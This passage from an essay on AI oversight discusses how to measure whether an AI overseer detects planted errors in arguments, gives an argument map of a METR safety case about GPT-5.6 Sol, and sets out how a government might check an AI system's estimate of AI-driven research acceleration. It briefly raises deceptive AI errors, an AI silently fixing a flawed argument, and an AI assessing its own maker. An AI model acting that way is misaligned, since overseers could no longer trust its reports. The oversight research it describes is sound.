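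The last row is the closest to the case of a right answer with wrong reasoning. The best model and the human experts both scored lowest on it, and the experts did hardly better than the model. This suggests that experts often disagree about what is wrong with such an argument.

A poor score on these problems is a good reason to distrust an overseer on harder ones, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it can be trusted. Detection rates don't carry over well even between solvable subjects. The model that named 48% of the errors in mathematics and science named 5% in medicine. Recchia and colleagues also point out that artificial errors may differ from those of a deceptive AI. And on a solvable problem, the checker may work out the answer and compare rather than check the reasoning.

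A closer test would plant errors in an argument about the unanswered question itself. Experimenters can do this without knowing the answer, because if they change a figure so that the conclusion no longer follows, they know they have made an error. The test would show whether the overseer can follow an argument on that subject, but not whether it would notice a mistake that the experimenters can't recognise themselves.

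False alarms are harder to count, because the original argument may contain errors that nobody knows about. In two of Dong's studies, some of the AI auditor's flags on supposedly clean items pointed to real defects, so the false alarm rate partly measured the experimenter's mistakes.

Small changes to an overseer's instructions can also change its detection rate. When Dong added one sentence telling the auditor to look for behaviour that the visible tests did not cover, the auditor flagged 25 of 56 faulty programs instead of 10. The added sentence may also have led it to flag more correct programs, though that increase could be due to chance. A detection rate therefore applies only to an overseer with the same instructions as the one tested.

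### Making the argument explicit

An overseer can ask an AI system to set out its claims, reasons and assumptions as an argument map. Developers can do the same for the safety of a whole system in a safety case. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave a short argument of this type about GPT-5.6 Sol. In outline:

```
1. GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

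   BECAUSE
     2. Its software and research abilities are not significantly
        beyond those of the best existing models.
          BECAUSE
            3. Other benchmark scores and the long-term trend
               point to this.
     4. [The best existing models could not fully automate
         AI research.]
```

Claim 4 connects the comparison with other models to the conclusion, and is easy to miss in the prose. Epoch AI's later test supports this claim, since GPT-5.6 Sol itself fell far short of the human researchers. Claim 3 relies partly on scores from OpenAI, the model's developer. METR had also measured the length of tasks the model could complete, but did not consider the figures robust.

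This kind of argument works only while models lack the dangerous ability. Once claim 4 is false, the developer has to argue that a capable system is under control or can be trusted, which is harder to support with benchmark scores. METR expects a model's alignment, roughly whether it pursues the goals its developers intend, to matter more as its abilities grow.

AI could draw such maps for people in seconds, but it might fix a bad argument without saying so, as it can when translating a proof into Lean. There seems to be no published experiment on whether AI-drawn maps or AI safety cases improve a reader's judgement. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could plant errors in several arguments, randomly give readers either the prose or a map, and count missed errors and false alarms.

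### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. It guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. They forecast that in 2027 AI will probably become good enough for a company to prefer it to all its human researchers.

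Events will eventually show whether that forecast was right, but the figure of 1.7 can't be checked the same way, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved in the same months without AI. Suppose a government asks an AI system for its own estimate, and the system gives the same figure for the same reasons.

The government would first settle what the record contains. This is already difficult because Anthropic redacted part of METR's report, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The company could show the redacted material to an authority that decides how much to disclose, as in the European court's treatment of trade secrets. The system would also be held to the reasons it gave. If the 80% turned out to be unsupported, it would have to withdraw the 1.7 rather than look for another way to reach the same number.

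The government might defer to the system on the statistics, because the system could have a good record on similar calculations. But the government should review the 80% figure afresh, because nobody has a track record of dividing the credit for faster research in this way, and if Anthropic had made the system, the system would be assessing its own maker.

Approving the method first would mean choosing how to measure progress, which months to compare, and how to separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as more computing power. METR compared progress before and after October 2025. Those figures are already known and could influence any new plan for analyzing them, but the government could set a plan now for the next six months.

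The government could test its reviewers by giving some of them altered copies of the argument. One copy might credit AI with the whole acceleration while still citing the 80%. Another might narrow METR's range to between 1.8 and 2.2. Reviewers who missed these changes would be poor judges of the original, but those who caught them might still not notice if the 80% was wrong.

A map would separate the claim that AI is speeding up research from the forecast that it will soon replace the researchers. The two tests of AI-run research count against the forecast, at least for the models they used. They count much less against the speed-up, because the agents were good at engineering. A map would also expose an assumption in the arithmetic. If the causes of faster progress multiply one another, AI's share of a doubling is

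2^0.8 ≈ 1.74,

which matches the published figure. If they add, it is 1.8. That difference is small beside the uncertainty in METR's estimates. The multiplying formula gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top. If AI accounted for 50% of a doubling instead of 80%, the answer would be 1.4, and the choice between those two percentages rests on METR's judgement.
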